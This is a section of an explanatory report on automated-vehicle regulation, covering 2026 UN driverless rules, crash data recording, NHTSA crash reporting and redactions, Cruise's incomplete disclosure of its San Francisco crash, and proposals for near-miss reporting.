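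### What the law requires

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two texts because countries belong to different agreements. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, which include the United States. UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of a 1958 agreement, who recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

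Both texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring after release than on tests with a pass mark, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

In early December 2026, neither text by itself required manufacturers to make a safety case. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but that does not fit the procedure for Regulation No. 185. The United Nations received the draft from the agreement's committee on 28 July (United Nations, 2026) and will consider it adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months. The draft therefore can't be adopted before late January 2027.

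Each member of the 1998 agreement decides whether to put the global regulation into national law. The United States "almost certainly" will not, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Sidley. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a flexible argument about unreasonable risk.

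No US federal rule requires a safety case for an automated car. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and may include a chapter on safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. Its earlier guidance invited companies to submit safety self-assessments. The NTSB criticised this in 2019 because submission was optional and NHTSA published no evaluation of the assessments it received.

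*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has set the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. An authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, whereas US manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

The UN rules set few requirements specific to perception. The draft that Sidley analysed required the system to detect and respond to objects relevant to driving, and to reduce the severity of a collision it can't avoid. It set no minimum detection distance or maximum miss rate. Two manufacturers could therefore submit safety cases with very different figures for detecting pedestrians at night, and each authority would have to judge whether those figures were good enough.

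Governments are discussing gaps in the new texts. For a meeting in October 2026, the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no instructions for assessing them. Japan warned that authorities may be unable to see how an end-to-end system makes decisions, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of a crash, and proposed working out whether such systems need their own requirements.

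## What has to be recorded and reported after a failure?

Outsiders can find the cause of a crash only if the machine stored what its software was doing and the company hands over that record. Uber's test car stored enough data for a detailed timeline of the Tempe crash, but after the San Antonio crash, the NTSB could not determine whether the Ford's sensors had detected the stopped Honda.

### The minimum record

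The crashes suggest a list of what a machine should store.

| What to store | What investigators can learn from it | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Whether better software could have recognised the object | Uber replayed the Tempe data through newer software |
| Categories | Whether the software misclassified the object or kept changing its label | Tempe: never "pedestrian" |
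| Tracks | Whether the software lost the object or its history | San Francisco: tracking failed 2 seconds before impact |
| Predicted paths | Where the software expected the object to go | Tempe: along the next lane |
| Motion plans | How the machine meant to respond | San Francisco: pulling over after the impact |
| Suppressed actions | Whether the machine held back a response | San Antonio: impossible to tell |
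| Alerts | Whether a person had time to act | Philadelphia: requested, but may not have sounded |
| The supervisor's gaze, hands and pedals | What the person was doing | Katy, Texas: accelerator fully pressed |

The record also needs the software version, any sensor faults and timestamps from a common clock. In Philadelphia, investigators had to align the times from two of the Ford's systems. At 72 mph, a half-second error in that alignment would misplace the car by 16 metres.

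Recording has to start well before an impact and continue after it. Cruise's software began tracking the pedestrian 38 seconds before its car hit her, and the car came to its final stop almost 9 seconds after hitting her. A recorder that switched off at impact would have missed the car dragging her.

Limited storage is a weak reason to leave the software's decisions out of the record. Suppose a car stores 500 bytes about each of 100 tracked objects ten times a second. That comes to half a megabyte per second, or 45 megabytes for 90 seconds, less than many phones use for a minute of video. Raw camera and lidar data take far more space, but the car could keep them only for crashes and other unusual events, such as hard braking.

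### Uber's full log and Ford's two seconds

Uber needed detailed logs to improve software it was still developing, whereas Ford was selling a finished product and, as the NTSB notes, recorded data about its automation voluntarily. The main BlueCruise module stored only the last two seconds before a crash, with one small, blurry camera image per second. The driver in Philadelphia would have needed an alert more than three seconds before impact to stop in time, so the recording missed the period when an alert could have prevented the crash.

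In San Antonio, the module saved nothing. Ford suggested the car had suddenly lost power, but police photographs and video show its hazard lights flashing after the crash. A separate programme that sent data to Ford during the drive had stopped recording five and a half minutes before the crash. In Philadelphia, the same programme had recorded nothing since the previous night.

Investigators also needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system. Without this help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have confirmed that BlueCruise was on.

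US rules do not require carmakers to record any of this. The federal standard for event data recorders, the "black boxes" in cars, covers basics such as speed and braking. In December 2024, NHTSA lengthened the required recording from 5 to 20 seconds and raised the rate from two to ten samples a second, but it did not require data on automation. It dropped its plan to consider such a requirement in 2025. In the European Union, all new passenger cars since July 2024 have had to record the state of their safety systems. The NTSB believes this requirement effectively covers partial automation.

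The NTSB recommended that new US cars with partial automation record at least whether the system was available and engaged, any refusal to engage, driver alerts and system faults. These records would show whether the automation was on. But the list does not mention detected objects or suppressed braking, so investigators with only these records might still be unable to tell whether the system missed an obstacle or detected it but suppressed braking.

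### Katy, Texas: the driver's account and the pedal data

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, crashed through the brick wall of a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on. The NTSB reported in July that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

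Here the recorded data ruled out the most obvious suspicion about the software. Without them, the public would have had only conflicting accounts from the driver and the company. The pedal data show that the driver pressed the accelerator, but not why. He might have mistaken it for the brake, for example, or reacted to something the car had just done. To distinguish these possibilities, investigators would need a record of what both he and the software did in the preceding seconds.

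### What companies must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report crashes in which driving automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A crash like the one in Katy can therefore be reportable even if the driver had overridden the system. The order named 106 manufacturers and operators in May 2026, and it does not require car owners to report anything.

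The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. It sets these deadlines, counted from when the company receives notice of the crash:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Partial automation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
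| A vehicle has to be towed, with none of the above | 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage, if the company expects it to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month | No report |
| Near miss | No report | No report |

Companies previously had one day to report deaths, hospital cases and crashes involving vulnerable road users. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the short deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. The 2025 version also dropped the requirement to report partial automation crashes when towing was the only reason they had to be reported.

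A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order runs for three years from 24 April 2025. NHTSA decided in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) to keep the order unchanged for now and announced plans to make it a permanent regulation. The law firm Sidley notes that the new rule may also widen the reporting requirements.

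NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The order's form has no separate fields for the object's category, its predicted path or any suppressed braking. A company would normally explain these in the written account, which it can ask NHTSA to withhold.

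According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla has redacted the description of the crash in 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Tesla may have more detailed data to protect, but the other companies' practice suggests that a carmaker can usually describe a crash without revealing trade secrets.

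*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars stopped. A car might stop because it has detected an obstacle that isn't there, because the driver has braked, or because the driver has stopped responding to alerts. Each cause would need a different remedy, and the public cannot tell which one applies.

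Journalists try to fill the gaps by matching the time, place and vehicle in a redacted report with local news. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more matches. A match can show that the automation was reported as engaged in a particular fatal crash, but not that it caused the crash.

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, argues that details of crashes on public roads should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". NHTSA replies that federal law forbids it to release confidential business information, but that it will keep reviewing whether it can publish more. The dispute is therefore largely about whether crash details count as confidential business information.

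### The crashes that never reach the database

The reporting deadline starts only when the company learns of the crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum post almost two weeks after it happened. It learned of the Philadelphia crash when NTSB investigators contacted it, about a month after that crash. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed, so the company had no reliable way to detect a serious crash remotely.

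Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 partial automation crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine other carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes through data sent by its cars. The NTSB's percentages imply that all other companies combined learned of about a quarter of theirs this way.

Suppose two companies' cars each have 1,000 reportable crashes. If one company learns of 90% of them and the other of 5%, the first will appear in the database 900 times and the second 50 times. Disparities like these are one reason the NTSB considers the database incomplete.

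Tesla's reports may be incomplete too. In March 2026, NHTSA found that limits in how the company stored and labelled its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which could have led to under-reporting. One fatal crash in the agency's inquiry into crashes in poor visibility happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it until 27 June 2024. In August 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into reports that Tesla had submitted months late. The company blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

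Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its cars remotely to be required to look for crashes. The NTSB goes further and recommends that every new car with partial automation notify its manufacturer of reportable crashes. NHTSA declined to change its definition of notice, pointing out that the definition already covers information from any source. But a company that receives no information has nothing to report, and NHTSA acknowledges on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that manufacturers may not know of a crash unless the owner contacts them.

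The order also does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 crashes with Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Without the mileage, readers cannot tell whether the software became more dangerous or people used it more. NHTSA refused to add mileage because it uses the order as an early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The order has been useful for that purpose, since such reports prompted the agency's inquiry into Tesla's performance in poor visibility.

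### What Cruise disclosed and left out

A company that knows about a crash can also leave out the most important part when reporting it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told officials and journalists about the San Francisco crash. In its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission, the firm found that more than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials, knew about the dragging before Cruise met with regulators on 3 October 2023, the day after the crash.

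In those meetings, Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging. Staff planned to let the video "speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging unless asked. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw it without problems and discussed the dragging with Cruise the same day. NHTSA received a copy within hours of its meeting.

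Cruise showed journalists a version of the video that ended just before its car hit the woman. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that their car, not the Nissan, had caused the crash. Their account of the Nissan's role was true, but it gave the public a false impression of what the Cruise car had done.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Smith points out that Cruise mentioned it in its 30-day report only after General Motors urged it to. The earlier reports could mislead even a regulator that already had the video, because staff might rely on the written account when they search for similar crashes.

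Cruise lost its California permits and paid three penalties totaling about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of its size. The Public Utilities Commission imposed a $112,500 penalty in June 2024, and NHTSA imposed one of $1.5 million that September for incomplete crash reports. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing the permits was probably a stronger deterrent than the penalties, because it stopped the service.

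Quinn Emanuel's report is good evidence of what Cruise's employees knew. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors. But it did not interview the officials, so its account of the meetings relies mainly on Cruise's side. It also could not establish conclusively which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen.

The firm's clients included both General Motors and Cruise. Smith notes that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors. The report also leaves the safety of the cars to engineers. A commissioned report can therefore settle who inside the company knew something and when, particularly if its findings are unfavourable to the client. Only an investigator who can question both sides and publish without the company's consent can settle what outsiders were told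 or whether the product is safe.

### Robots away from the road

The Standing General Order has no equivalent for robots in US factories and warehouses. Employers must report a worker's death to the federal workplace safety agency within 8 hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. These reports come from the employer, not the robot's manufacturer, and describe the injury rather than what the robot detected.

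The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. This requirement was to take effect in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the high-risk rules it depends on until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cars are exempt from the reporting requirement because the EU regulates them under separate vehicle laws.

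The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires some autonomous machines to record data about their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. Authorities can request the data, but the regulation does not create a public database.

Britain plans to appoint inspectors for automated vehicles under a 2024 law, which the government aims to bring fully into force in the second half of 2027. Like the NTSB, the inspectors will look for causes without assigning blame. They will investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles, but not those involving only warehouse robots or partially automated cars.

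A death in South Korea shows what can be lost without a technical investigation that the public can read. In November 2023, an industrial robot at a vegetable packing plant grabbed and crushed a man who worked for a robotics company. He was reportedly checking the robot's sensor before a test run that sensor problems had already delayed. According to widely repeated news reports, the robot had mistaken him for a box of peppers.

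A police official gave the Associated Press a different explanation. He did not think the robot was sophisticated enough to confuse a person with a box, and believed it had probably reacted because the man was carrying a box near it. If software for recognising people failed, the manufacturer would need to improve it. If the robot grabbed whatever triggered its sensor, a better remedy would be a fence or a switch that cuts the power when someone enters. No public technical report appears to show which explanation is right, so other factories cannot be sure what to fix.

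### Should companies report near misses in confidence?

Few perception failures end in a crash. Of Cruise's 1,113 reported conflicts with pedestrians, for example, only five were collisions. A regulator that sees only the collisions has very few cases in which to find a pattern.

Aviation has collected reports of near misses since the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped, but United had warned only its own pilots. Partly in response, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs the system, removes names and other identifying details from the reports, and publishes many of them. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation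 can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

Confidentiality could help with automated machines for a similar reason. A company is more likely to report an embarrassing failure if competitors and lawyers can't use the report against it, and the report could help another company that might have the same fault. But anonymity would be hard to preserve. Only a few companies run driverless taxis in the US, so a report that names the city could easily identify the operator.

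Pilots often realise that they have had a near miss, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may record an uneventful drive. A reporting system that relied on the car's own logs to identify incidents would therefore miss some of the worst perception errors. Companies would also have to look for hard braking by other vehicles, complaints from passengers and pedestrians, and video from outside the car. In Austin, for example, the school district documented Waymo's school bus violations.

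NHTSA declined to require near-miss reports because they would increase the burden on companies. A large fleet could indeed produce thousands of trivial reports. A narrower system could collect only cases in which a person was nearby and the machine detected them late, lost track of them or withheld braking.

But confidential reporting should not replace public crash reports. Someone injured in a crash has an interest in knowing what happened, and outsiders need the facts to check whether the company has fixed the problem. Cruise's conduct shows the danger of letting a company decide which facts about an injury matter. Reports of near misses could be confidential, while reports of crashes that hurt someone would be published.

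### A model form, completed for Tempe

A public crash report could trace each error from detection to impact. The form below uses facts that the NTSB published about the Tempe crash, except for the latest time to brake, which is an estimate from the recorded speeds.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Machine and supervision | Volvo XC90 test vehicle; Uber's automated driving system in control; one operator |
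| Time and place | 9:58 p.m., 18 March 2018; Mill Avenue, Tempe, Arizona |
| Outcome | One pedestrian killed; impact at 39 mph |
| Sensor faults | None reported |
| First detection | By radar, 5.6 seconds before impact, about 107 metres ahead |
| Categories assigned | Vehicle, other and bicycle, with repeated changes; never pedestrian |
| Tracking | History lost at each change of category |
| Predicted path | Stationary or along the next lane; first predicted in the car's lane 1.2 seconds before impact |
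| Motion plan | Steer around her to the right, 1.5 seconds before impact; abandoned 0.3 seconds later |
| Latest time to brake | About 2.1 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits |
| Suppressed actions | Planned braking held back for one second |
| Safety systems switched off | Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking |
| Alerts | One, 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Supervisor's state | Looking down from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact; braked 0.7 seconds after it |
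| Evidence kept | Sensor data, software log, road video and cabin video |
| Reason for the wrong categories | She was crossing away from a crosswalk, according to the NTSB's technical report |
| Not established | Whether the car's final slowdown began before the operator took the wheel |
| Similar events | Not known; the company should search the logs from about 50,000 earlier trips on the route |

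A company could complete the first three rows within five days and add the rest once its engineers had read the log. The form does not reveal source code or how the neural networks work, so a company would have little reason to redact it. To complete the last row, the company would have to check whether its cars had already made the same error without hitting anyone.
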